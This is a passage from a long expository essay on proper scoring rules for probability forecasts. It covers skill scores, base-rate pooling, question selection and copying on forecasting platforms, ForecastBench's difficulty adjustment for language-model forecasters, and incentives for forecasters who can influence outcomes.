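The collective score encourages less hedging. Suppose the collection covers ten days, the reference is the base rate of those same ten days, and it has rained on one of the first nine. She again believes that the chance of rain on the last day is 50%. Rain would make the total reference loss 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and a dry day would make it 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. Errors on a dry day therefore still count for more, and her best report is 36%. In a collection of a hundred days, with ten rainy days among the first ninety-nine, her best report is 48%. Murphy found that hedging under the collective score is generally modest and shrinks as the collection grows, and that with a hundred or more forecasts the score is approximately strictly proper.

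The Brier skill score is proper if the reference loss is a constant, which it can be when the base rate comes from other data, such as earlier years. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) make this point in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* and add that people usually estimate the base rate from the sample itself. A proper skill score therefore needs a long independent record, which weather services often have but forecasters of elections or wars may not.

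The reference can also be a rival's forecast. Colin, writing from the US National Weather Service in *How Traditional NWS Verification Encourages "Hedging", and a Possible Remedy*, distinguishes forecasting accurately from competing against a rival.

Even with a constant reference, zero skill has no unique meaning. Meteorologists call a score *equitable* if every forecaster who ignores the evidence and always reports a single number has the same expected score. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no proper score which averages separate scores for each forecast is equitable. For example, if the base rate is 30%, a strictly proper rule must give a constant report of 30% a better expected score than a constant report of 50%. Under the Brier rule, their expected losses are 0.21 and 0.25.

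A forecasting system can therefore have negative skill against one unskilled reference and positive skill against another. Suppose its loss is 0.24. Its skill is −0.14 against a constant forecast of 30%, but 0.43 against someone who reports 100% on a random 30% of days and 0% on the others, because that person's expected loss is 0.42. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a system to beat the best possible unskilled forecast, or dropping the word "skill" and comparing systems directly in pairs.

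### Winkler's asymmetric rules

Winkler built the base rate into the scoring rule instead. In *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994), he objects that commonly used rules are symmetric, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster has her worst expected score at 50%, whatever the local base rate. In a town where it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who can identify a day with a 50% chance of rain knows more than the base rate. Yet her expected Brier loss that day is 0.25, compared with 0.16 for a colleague who forecasts the base rate on a day with a 20% chance.

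His remedy puts the lowest point at a baseline c, usually the base rate. The quadratic version is

Score if the event happens = [(1 − c)² − (1 − r)²] ÷ T

Score if it does not = [c² − r²] ÷ T

where T is (1 − c)² if the report r is at or above the baseline, and c² if it is below. The numerators are the baseline's Brier loss minus the forecaster's, the same subtraction that Forbes uses to move a baseline. Dividing by T stretches the two sides of the scale so that a correct forecast of 0% or 100% earns exactly 1. An honest forecaster then expects

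G(p) = ((p − c)/(1 − c))² if p is at or above c

G(p) = ((c − p)/c)² if p is below c

This curve is strictly convex and touches zero at c, so the rule is strictly proper. T depends on which side of the baseline her forecast is on, but not on whether the event happens, so it does not create the incentive to hedge that the skill score for individual forecasts does.

If the baseline chance of rain is 20%, a report of 60% is halfway from the baseline to certainty. It scores (0.64 − 0.16)/0.64 = 0.75 if it rains and (0.04 − 0.36)/0.64 = −0.5 if it doesn't. If 60% is the true chance, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.25. A report of 10% is halfway from the baseline to zero. It scores 0.75 if it stays dry and −4.25 if it rains, so if 10% is the true chance, the expected score is also 0.25.

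The stretching changes how much an error lowers the expected score. With a 20% baseline, reporting 5% when the true probability is 15% lowers it by 0.25, while reporting 40% when the true probability is 50% lowers it by only 0.016, although both errors are ten percentage points. A forecaster would therefore concentrate her effort on days that might be drier than usual. That suits a client who wants to know when dry weather is almost certain, but not one who worries about storms. The client also has to choose the baseline without looking at the outcomes, because otherwise T will vary with them and hedging can again raise the expected score.

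Winkler applied the quadratic version to a large set of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service. Murphy had already identified strictly proper standardised versions of the Brier score in his paper on hedging, so the quadratic version wasn't the first proper alternative to a skill score.

The choice of scoring rule can change how forecasters rank. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who all forecast the same 21 yes-or-no world events. One asymmetric rule put most weight on errors among high-probability forecasts. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the Brier ranking, but it put the Brier rule's sixth-placed forecaster first. The Brier and logarithmic rules are both symmetric, yet their rankings had a correlation of only 0.15, largely because the logarithmic rule heavily penalised a few confident mistakes. Ten forecasters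 are too few to show how large such changes usually are, but differences in difficulty cannot explain the changes because all ten forecast the same events.

### Pooling places with different base rates

Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 90% in another, and the forecaster in each town repeats the local rate every day. Both have a Brier loss of 0.09. If an analyst pools equal numbers of days from the two towns, the overall base rate is 50% and the reference loss is 0.25. The apparent skill is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, although neither forecaster knows anything beyond the local average. In Murphy's partition, all of this apparent skill comes from resolution, because the forecasts differ between the towns, even though they are the same for rainy and dry days within each town.

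*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) showed this effect with an imaginary planet with two small islands, where forecasters know only each island's usual weather. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days of temperatures on each island from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other. For each day, they drew a hundred forecasts from the island's distribution, independently of the actual temperature, and used the share above zero as the forecast probability of a temperature above zero.

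Skill should have been zero throughout, but the pooled Brier skill score rose as the islands' climates grew further apart. When α is 1, temperatures are above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, which gives an apparent skill of about 0.46. When α is 2, the apparent skill is about 0.91. Two other common measures of skill also rose. When the climates differ greatly, almost any forecast looks nearly perfect, so the pooled score also hides differences between good and mediocre forecasting systems.

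A second simulation exposed a problem with weighting. The event was now a temperature above 2, and the average temperature on both islands was 0. Forecasts on the first island were again worthless, and those on the second had a correlation of 0.9 with the actual temperature. Hamill and Juras then increased the spread of temperatures on the second island from 1 to 3 without changing the correlation. This raised the frequency of the event there from about 3% of days to 26%, while the frequency on the first island stayed at about 2%.

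They measured yes-or-no forecasts with the equitable threat score, which compares correct warnings with false alarms and missed events after allowing for the correct warnings expected by chance. At a spread of 1, the islands scored about 0 and 0.42, and pooling their forecasts gave 0.19, close to the average. At a spread of 3, they scored about 0 and 0.53, but pooling gave 0.50 because the second island supplied more than 98% of the correct warnings.

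For the Brier skill score, the weights are the entropies of the local base rates. Suppose an analyst corrects the first problem by adding up the losses from both islands and dividing by the sum of the local reference losses. With equal numbers of days, the result is

Combined skill = Σ (local entropy × local skill) ÷ Σ local entropy

The two towns now have a combined skill of zero, which is correct. On the islands, however, the entropies are about 0.023 and 0.192 at a spread of 3, so the second island gets 89% of the weight. Places whose events are hardest to predict from the base rate get the most weight in the average. Hamill and Juras therefore recommend calculating a separate skill score for each climate, then averaging the scores, weighted by the number of forecasts.

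Slides on the same work by Hamill and Juras contain a smaller example. On one dry day, forecasters in two places both report a 5% chance of more than 5 mm of rain. The base rate is 5% in the first place and 25% in the second, so their skills are 0 and 0.96. Pooling their losses gives 0.92, and averaging their skills gives 0.48. (This shows only the effect of weighting, since using the loss of a single day as the reference brings back the incentive to hedge.)

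The difference is also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of precipitation forecasts for the contiguous United States, using a threshold of 5 mm in a day. Pooling all locations in one table gave an equitable threat score of about 0.415, although most locations scored well below that. The same forecasts scored about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often precipitation reached the threshold and averaged the groups' scores.

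Their other remedy is to change the event, by asking whether the temperature will exceed the local median instead of whether it will exceed zero. Every place then has a base rate of 50%, and always forecasting 50% shows no skill. But someone who needs to know about frost or flooding may have no use for a forecast about the local median. They also advise analysts to describe exactly how they calculated their scores, and to check that forecasts of the local base rate score zero.

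Separate averages also have drawbacks. Small groups make the scores noisy, and estimating a local base rate from the same few days makes the reference look too good and the forecaster too bad. Places where the event is rare can also sharply lower the average skill. An error of 0.1 adds the same amount to the Brier score everywhere, but it lowers skill by 0.04 where the base rate is 50% and by about 1 where it is 1%.

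One could object that pooling just measures skill against a different base rate, that of all the places together, and so isn't an error. Hamill and Juras raise this objection in their slides and answer that people can calculate scores this way but shouldn't, because readers will mistake differences in climate for forecasting skill. Their answer is convincing when everyone already knows the local climate, but it doesn't settle how finely to divide the record. An analyst could split each town's days by season and then by the morning's air pressure, and with each split the base rates would account for some of what had looked like the forecaster's skill. If every group contained only days with the same true probability, even a perfect forecaster would have zero skill.

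Coarse groups have the opposite problem. Hoessly's three populations all have a base rate of 50% but differ in entropy, and a forecaster who gives the true probabilities has a skill of 0 in the first, one-third in the second and 1 in the third.

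## Forecasters who pick their questions: markets, tournaments and benchmarks

A weather service decides which days its forecasters must predict, but participants on platforms such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus choose which questions about elections, wars and technology to answer. They can therefore get a good average score by picking events that are easy to predict.

### Skipping questions to protect an average

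Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, work out which questions such a forecaster should avoid. Suppose her average Brier loss so far is 0.16, the expected loss from an honest forecast of an event with a 20% or 80% chance. A question with a true probability of 30% has an expected loss of 0.21, even if she knows and reports the exact probability. Answering it after ten others would raise her expected average to about 0.165. Any question with a probability between 20% and 80% would also raise her expected average, so she should skip them all. In general, a forecaster whose average loss is a(1 − a), with a below ½, should answer only questions with a probability below a or above 1 − a.

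Any report between 40% and 60% is certain to worsen her average of 0.16, because it is more than 0.4 away from either outcome and its loss is therefore more than 0.4² = 0.16. For example, if she reports 45%, her loss is 0.2025 if the event does not happen and 0.3025 if it does. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster with an average loss of 0.5 should also skip questions between 20% and 80%, and any report between about 39% and 61% is certain to worsen her average.

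The range of questions she should skip widens as her average improves. At an average loss of 0.09, she should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, and at 0.0099, every question between 1% and 99%. Her best strategy is ultimately to answer only the most predictable question on the site, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest value. A platform can require a minimum number of answers, but she will then choose the easiest questions to meet it.

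The Brier rule is still proper here, so once the forecaster has chosen her questions, she gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes on each. But choosing the questions also lets her control the entropy, which she couldn't do when someone else chose the event.

Adding up the losses instead of averaging them makes matters worse, because losses are never negative and someone who answers nothing gets the best possible total. A platform can fix this by crediting 0.25 for each answer, which amounts to setting Forbes's baseline at 50%. An informed forecaster's expected score on a question is then never below zero, so she has no reason to skip any. However, she expects to gain 0.2401 from a 99% event and nothing from a coin toss, so if she only has time for fifty questions, she will still choose the easiest fifty.

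### Scoring forecasters against the crowd

Tournaments often use a relative score, which compares a forecaster with the other participants. Take it to be the crowd's Brier loss minus hers, so that higher is better. (Sempere and Lawsen use the opposite sign.) If the crowd reports c, she reports r and the true probability is p, then

**Expected relative score = (c − p)² − (r − p)²**

When two people forecast the same event, the entropy cancels out of the difference between their scores. If she and the crowd both report the true probability, the expected difference is zero for both a coin toss and a 99% event.

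If the platform averages relative scores, a forecaster still has a reason to skip questions on which her expected lead over the crowd is smaller than her average lead so far. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to have average leads of more than 0.05. A forecaster with an average lead of 0.05 who knows the true probability should answer only when the crowd is wrong by more than √0.05, or about 22 percentage points. If the crowd says 5% and she knows the event will not happen, the client would presumably want her correction, but reporting 0% earns her a lead of only 0.0025 and lowers her average. Sempere and Lawsen give half this figure, which is also far below 0.05.

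Adding up relative scores solves this problem, because 0.0025 is better than the zero she gets for not answering. But it can also reward her for answering when she knows nothing, if the platform compares her loss with the average loss of the other forecasters instead of the loss of their average forecast.

For example, suppose half of the others report 40% and half report 80%, and she copies their average, 60%. If the event happens, their losses of 0.36 and 0.04 average 0.20, and hers is 0.16. If it doesn't, theirs average 0.40 and hers is 0.36. Either way, her loss is 0.04 below their average. This gain always equals the variance of the other forecasts, so it is positive unless they all agree. An expert who knew the true probability was 65% would expect to gain 0.0425, only 0.0025 more than the copier.

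Copying makes the crowd's forecast slower to change. If ten informed forecasters move from 30% to 70% while thirty copiers stay at 30%, the average forecast only reaches 40%. Sempere and Lawsen note that people who copy the crowd to save effort are also unlikely to update often. One of the two, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by predicting only the community median. Sempere and Lawsen are not worried about newcomers who start from the crowd's forecast and adjust it a little, since small adjustments may be enough to improve it.

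Relative scores also give forecasters a reason to keep information to themselves, because anything a forecaster explains to her rivals reduces her lead. Sempere and Lawsen suggest this may be why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open have blank comments. A forecaster could also open extra accounts and fill them with bad forecasts to improve her relative score.

### Market scoring rules

The economist Robin Hanson proposed comparing each forecast with the one before it, in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003). Under his market scoring rule, each question has a single public forecast that anyone can change. Once the outcome is known, the person who made a change receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Write D(p, r) for the divergence of a report r from the truth p. Someone who changes the forecast from c to r then expects

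[G(p) − D(p, r)] − [G(p) − D(p, c)] = D(p, c) − D(p, r)

The G(p) terms cancel, so a forecaster who honestly reports the correct probability earns, on average, the divergence of the old forecast from that probability. Under the logarithmic rule, moving a forecast from 50% to a correct 60% earns 0.020 on average. Repeating a correct forecast of 99% earns nothing, and changing it to 90% loses 0.071 on average.

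The sponsor does not pay twice for the same information either. If five people change the forecast in turn, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the sponsor pays only the final forecast's score minus the opening forecast's score. If the question opens at 50%, this payment cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693, however many people take part.

Easy events can still be profitable if the opening forecast is poor. A sponsor who opens every question at 50% offers the first participant an expected reward of 0.637 on a question that anyone would put at 99%, and zero on a fair coin flip. Participants will race to answer the obvious questions, so the sponsor will mostly pay for speed. Opening each question at a sensible base rate removes much of this reward.

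Once the public forecast is reasonable, forecasters who do research can gain more on events that are harder to predict. Suppose the current forecast c is the best anyone can make from public information, and a forecaster can find out the answer in advance. She gains −ln c if the event is going to happen and −ln(1 − c) if it is not. Her expected gain is the entropy H(c), which is 0.693 for a coin toss and 0.056 for a 99% event. This reverses the usual preference for predictable events, at least when the answers to both questions are equally easy to find. A sponsor who worries about a 1% chance of disaster may need to multiply the rewards on that question to get anyone to research it.

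Under Hanson's rule, honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for people who make one report. A forecaster who plans to report again can push the forecast the wrong way, wait for others to follow and then correct it. If nobody reacts, her two changes together pay the same as one honest change. She gains more if others push the forecast further in the wrong direction, and loses if somebody else corrects it first.

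People can also mislead a market from outside. Sempere and Lawsen describe a July 2017 poll from an unknown firm that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On PredictIt, where traders buy and sell shares with each other, the price of a share in her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before ending the day at 70. A political scientist who looked into the case thought the pollsters mainly wanted to make mischief, but someone who had bet against Stabenow before the poll came out could have sold at a profit.

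### Metaculus's peer score

Metaculus's peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average logarithmic score of everyone else who answered the same question, so the entropy cancels here as well.

The comparison also solves a problem with numerical questions, on which participants give a probability density instead of a single probability. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the logarithmic score can then rise above zero, because a density can be greater than 1. The density also depends on the units. Asking for a length in metres instead of centimetres multiplies every density by 100, which adds the same amount to every forecaster's score and leaves the differences between scores unchanged.

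Copying the average forecast still earns points. In the earlier example, with half of the others at 40% and half at 80%, a copier who reports 60% gets a peer score of about 6 if the event happens and 14 if it does not. Under Hanson's rule, she would score zero for repeating the public forecast.

A peer score also depends on who else answers. Suppose the true probability is 70% and a forecaster reports it. She scores zero if the others are experts who also report 70%, but she can expect about 8 points if they are beginners who all report 50%. She may therefore prefer questions that attract less skilled forecasters, even if the experts' questions are more useful to the platform.

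### The case that choosing questions is a skill

The Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind Good Judgment Open, won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the project's data, which cover 498 closed questions over four seasons. Participants could make a first forecast at any time while a question was open, and they differed greatly in how active they were. The study's sample has 3,533 records, each covering one person in one season. Only 1,770 of them met the study's minimum for activity, which included answering at least ten questions with a written reason.

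To allow for difficulty, Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people. This resembles Hanson's rule, except that it uses the median of recent forecasts instead of the last one. For a whole season, they compared each person with the others on each question and averaged the results.

Psychologists have also borrowed a method from school testing, where pupils often take overlapping sets of questions. An item response theory (IRT) model estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. *An IRT forecasting model* applies this method to probability forecasts, because a mean Brier score makes people look more or less expert depending on which events they choose.

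Merkle, Steyvers, Mellers and Tetlock examined whether good forecasters choose their questions differently from bad ones, and whether those choices could help to measure ability, in *A Neglected Dimension of Good Forecasting Judgment* (2017), which also drew on the Good Judgment Project. They concluded that the choices matter. A model that treats skipped questions as missing by chance ignores this information. It can also overestimate a forecaster's ability, because someone who skips the questions she doesn't understand will look better on the rest than she would on the full set.

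Choosing questions well can reasonably be treated as a skill. A forecaster who knows which subjects she understands can spend her time where it helps most, and a client can learn something from which subjects she skips. Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project, advises forecasters to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to improve their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen accept that skipping questions can help forecasters divide their attention better, but they object to rewarding people for finding easier questions when someone needs answers to the hard ones.

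Much of this disagreement goes away if one asks why the forecaster chose the question. If she picks an event that she and everybody else put at 99%, the client learns nothing from her. Suppose she instead picks a question that the crowd puts at 30% because she has good evidence for 60%. If 60% is the correct probability, her expected Brier loss is 0.3² = 0.09 lower than the crowd's. Her own expected loss is still higher on the second question than on the first (0.24 against 0.0099), but her expected score relative to the crowd is 0.09 on the second and zero on the first. Relative scores therefore reward a useful kind of selectiveness, though they do not show how well she would do on questions that a client chose for her.

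### Language models on mixed sets of questions

AI developers and researchers now test language models as forecasters, often by their average Brier loss. Even when every forecaster answers the same questions, the mix of questions affects which kinds of skill count. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 questions about rare events, each with a base rate of 5%, and 50 questions with a base rate of 50%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate on the 50% questions. Another knows only the base rate on the rare events but reduces her average loss on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15.

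| Forecaster | Loss on 5% questions | Loss on 50% questions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rates | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Better on even questions | 0.0475 | 0.15 | 0.099 |

When forecasters are ranked by their average improvement in log score over a base-rate forecast, one who foresees every rare event finishes behind one who is moderately good at questions with even odds. Perfect foresight improves the expected score by at most the entropy of the outcome, which is small for rare events.

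The logarithmic rule nearly closes the gap between the third forecaster and the one who foresees the rare events. Suppose the third forecaster gets her loss of 0.15 by sorting the even questions into those with a chance of about 82% and those with a chance of about 18%. Her average logarithmic loss is then 0.338, against 0.347 for the other forecaster. Calculating a skill score separately for the even questions and the rare-event questions, then averaging the two, would reverse the ranking, with 0.2 for the third forecaster and 0.5 for the other.

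Paleka and colleagues go further and write that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% events from 60% events. This is true only of events with a base rate below about 1%. With equal numbers of questions, telling 40% events from 60% events lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24, while perfectly predicting which 5% events will happen lowers it by 0.0475. Their example is sound, though, and it matters to anyone who chooses a model by its average score, because an insurer, for instance, might well prefer the model in second place.

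Brier losses can vary far more between questions than between models. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven OpenAI and Anthropic models a briefing on each of 40 questions from the prediction platform Manifold and had them forecast the outcomes. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in Brier losses, and differences between models for 0.5%. In two other sets of 40 questions, the question's share was 77% and 61%, and the model's was 3.2% and 7.5%. Jenkins and Cardei warn that seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely, and they do not claim that the result holds for leaderboards in general.

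The share attributed to the question includes luck as well as entropy. If all seven models report 10% and the event happens, each receives a Brier penalty of 0.81, and a statistical model will attribute that loss to the question. This luck cancels out when we compare two models on the same questions, but not when they answer different ones.

In the first set of figures, questions account for 85.2% of the variance, models for 0.5% and everything else for 14.3%. Roughly speaking, if two models answer the same questions, chance differences shrink to the size of a typical difference between models after about 14.3/0.5, or 29, questions. If they answer different questions, it takes about (85.2 + 14.3)/0.5, or 199.

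### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compares how accurately language models and people forecast. It has a new set of 500 yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks. Half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and half are about data series such as share prices and counts of riots. At first everyone answered the same questions, so standard Brier scores were enough to rank them. Newer models have to answer different questions, because a model released in 2026 may already have learned from its training data what happened in 2024.

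Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* how to estimate each question's difficulty and adjust the Brier loss for it. For the data questions they use a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each loss as the sum of a term for the forecaster, a term for the question and noise.

The fixed-effects model can compare two forecasters who have no questions in common through a third who answered both sets. Suppose forecasters A and B answer one set of questions, with average losses of 0.20 and 0.18, and B and C answer a later set, with average losses of 0.12 and 0.11. C's average loss is 0.09 lower than A's. However, B's was 0.06 lower on the later set, so the model treats that set as 0.06 easier. After the adjustment, C is ahead of A by 0.03.

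For the market questions, the measure of difficulty is the Brier loss of the market price. The adjusted loss is the forecaster's loss minus the market's, so it is an average relative score.

In March 2026 ForecastBench began to publish its results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

**Brier Index = (1 − √Brier loss) × 100%**

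Here the Brier loss is the adjusted average. A perfect forecaster scores 100%, and someone who always reports 50% scores 50% when there is no adjustment. Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but they withdrew the claim after readers pointed out the mistake. With a single question, the square root turns the Brier loss into absolute loss, which rewards reports of 0% and 100%. The incentive to exaggerate is already small with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench uses hundreds.

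An adjusted loss can be negative, so taking its square root requires adding a constant first. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public code and data, finds that the benchmark adds the average difficulty of all its market questions. On 57 resolved market questions from July 2024, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had an average loss of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted loss is −0.0173. Adding the August 2026 constant of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, and an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or about 75.6.

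In April 2026 the same forecasts had an index of 80.3. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, and their adjusted loss had not changed. The constant had risen by 37% because the market did worse on the questions that had entered the pool. So the adjustment removes the effect of question difficulty from the comparison between forecasters, but the published index still depends on it through the constant. Two index values from the same day can be compared, but a change over time does not necessarily mean a change in skill.

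Copying the market price is again a good strategy. ForecastBench shows the current price to the models on its main leaderboard, and Bastani and colleagues found that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, then the top-ranked model, had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was given. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who always submitted the price shown would have had an index of 70.9 in August. ForecastBench's own test runs had a median of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so the models would have done better by submitting the price unchanged.

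Under a relative score, a copier earns about zero, which ranks high if most of the field scores below zero, as it does on ForecastBench. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts and, after correcting for the number of tests, found 442 significantly worse than the market and none significantly better. The essay says the forecasters lost to the price they had seen, but the adjusted score uses a price from about ten days later, which is more accurate and harder to beat. Metaculus prevents copying in its tournaments for AI bots by collecting their forecasts before it reveals the crowd's.

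### When the adjustment works

Adjusting for difficulty works best when many forecasters share many questions, and the simplest version compares two forecasters only on questions that both answered. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested his own forecasting system this way on two rounds of ForecastBench. Its overall Brier Index was 71.9 in the first round and 74.9 in the second. Grok 4.20 entered only the first round and scored 70.5, and Foresight entered only the second and scored 69.3. Their scores differ by only 1.2 points, but on the questions each shared with Murphy's system, Grok was 1.4 points behind it, a gap that chance could explain, and Foresight was 5.6 points behind. Murphy attributes 62% of the variance in performance on ForecastBench to differences in question difficulty.

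The adjustment is impossible if two forecasters share no questions and no chain of other forecasters links them. If A had answered only the first set in the earlier example and C only the second, and B had not existed, nobody could say whether C was better or had easier questions. If only one forecaster answers a question, the fixed-effects model can attribute the whole loss to the question, so the answer doesn't help estimate the forecaster's skill. Long chains are possible but unreliable, because the errors in the links add up. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them depended entirely on the models linking them.

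This weakness affects a prominent claim by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. In July 2026 it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI models had probably caught up. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human results came from a single exercise in July 2024 and that the extrapolation from them gets weaker every month. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about extrapolation follows from how the chain works. The Institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would replace the chain with a direct comparison.

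The adjustment also assumes that a harder question is harder by the same amount for everyone. Dominus finds that when the market's loss on a question is 0.1 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 higher. Subtracting the full 0.1 therefore gives the average forecaster a bonus of about 0.033 on questions where the market did badly. Part of this may be luck, because a surprising outcome raises a confident market's loss more than a cautious forecaster's. But Dominus also groups the questions by how close the market price was to 50%, which does not depend on the outcome. The average forecaster again did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%. The forecaster's score relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the groups with the most and least certain prices, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. For the strongest forecasters the difference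 was only 0.013, and allowing for it changed the superforecasters' result by 0.0006.

Simulations suggest that the adjustment is still much better than none. According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute compared several scores with the true ranking of simulated forecasters. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the adjusted Brier score, 0.81 for a peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score.

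Adjusting for difficulty is least reliable when forecasters choose questions because of what they privately know. Suppose ten specialists on Korean politics answer a question that everyone else avoids, and their average loss is 0.02. A model that estimates difficulty from those losses may rate the question as easy and give the specialists little credit for skill. If a large crowd of amateurs also answers, the specialists score far better than the crowd, and the model counts that lead as general ability that would carry over to questions about Brazil.

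A platform can avoid the problem by requiring everyone to answer the same questions. ForecastBench comes close to this within each round. A model must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark fills in any missing forecasts at 50%. Software can easily meet this requirement, but volunteers forecasting in their spare time might leave.

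## Experts who advise on a decision or can act on the outcome, from 2009

Many forecasters may be able to influence the events they predict. An employee who predicts whether a product will come out on time may be helping to build it, and a consultant who predicts how a strategy will turn out may determine whether the firm adopts it. Such forecasters can make a hard event easy to predict instead of looking for an easy one. The early theory assumed that this could not happen, but since 2009 several researchers have dropped that assumption. They call whoever requests the forecast and sets the reward the *principal*.

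### Forecasters who can change the outcome

Suppose a product has a 50% chance of coming out on time, and the firm pays an employee according to the Brier score of her forecast. If she forecasts honestly and doesn't influence the outcome, her expected score is −0.25. If she deletes essential files, the product is certain to be late, and she can report 0% and score zero. At $1,000 per point, the sabotage raises her expected pay by $250, so she gains from it if the effort and risk matter less to her than that. Making sure that the product comes out on time would raise her expected pay by the same amount, but it is probably much harder.

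Changing the probability from p to q changes the expert's expected score by G(q) − G(p). If the product had an 80% chance of success, making it certain to succeed would raise the expected score by 0.16, and so would making it certain to fail. Lowering its chance to 20% would not change the expected score, because a 20% event is as hard to predict as an 80% one, but lowering it to 10% would raise the score by 0.07.

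She may also be able to influence the outcome after she has made her forecast. If she has reported a 30% chance that the product will be on time, she scores −0.09 when it is late and −0.49 when it is on time, so making on-time delivery ten percentage points less likely raises her expected score by 0.04. Similarly, someone who has predicted that a job will take ten hours can slow down to make it take that long.

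In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) raise this problem for prediction markets. A market on whether a terrorist attack will happen could reward terrorism, and a firm's internal market on a product release could reward sabotage. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it gives nobody a reason to do things that harm the principal.

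For a single forecaster under a proper rule, this is a condition on the curve G, the expected score of an honest forecast. G must never fall as the principal's welfare rises, because otherwise the forecaster could gain by doing something that lowers that welfare. If the principal only wants the event to happen, G must rise throughout the range from p = 0 to p = 1. The plain Brier curve fails this condition because it falls until p reaches ½.

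A payment that depends only on the outcome can remove the incentive to sabotage. Adding 1 to the Brier score when the product is on time changes G to p². Sabotaging a release with a 50% chance of being on time then lowers the employee's expected score from 0.25 to zero, while making it certain to succeed raises the score to 1. A smaller bonus only partly solves the problem. With a bonus of 0.6, G is lowest at p = 0.2, and an employee on a project with a 10% chance of success still gains 0.03 by making sure it fails. No finite bonus is enough for the logarithmic rule. Even with a bonus of 3, a forecaster gains by making sure a project fails if its chance of success is below about 4.7%.

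Using bonuses to discourage sabotage becomes expensive when there are many forecasters. Suppose a firm runs a market under Hanson's rule, with Brier scores and an opening forecast of 50%. The firm never pays out more than 0.25 points in total on trades. If the public forecast is a correct 90%, a trader who changes it to 0% and then wrecks the project earns 0.81. The firm can discourage her by offering a bonus if the project succeeds. She has a 90% chance of receiving it if she leaves the project alone, so the bonus must be at least 0.9 to offset the 0.81. If any of twenty traders could wreck the project, the firm must offer the bonus to all of them, and it pays 18 points whenever the project succeeds.

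More sophisticated schemes also have this kind of cost. Shi and colleagues show that with n agents, any principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay out on the order of n times as much as one that ignores the risk of sabotage. They find a similar result when the agents can take only certain actions, or when the mechanism's designer is unsure what the principal wants. A typical firm may be far from the worst case, because most of its forecasters have no opportunity to sabotage anything, but if it doesn't know which forecasters have that opportunity, it would have to pay them all.

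### Forecasts that determine the decision

*Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out that the principal in this set-up only observes the outcome and pays. Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, consider a principal who must choose between actions. An expert forecasts each action's chance of success, and the principal takes the action with the highest forecast. The principal can score only the forecast for that action, because nobody finds out what would have happened under the others.

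In their example, a good action succeeds with probability 0.5 and a poor one with probability 0.25. Othman and Sandholm used the logarithmic rule, and Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a Brier version. The expert can report honestly, or she can falsely put the good action at 20%, so that the principal takes the poor one:

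| Report for the good action | Report for the poor action | Action taken | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Brier score plus 1 for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | Good | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | Poor | −0.1875 | −0.562 | 0.0625 |

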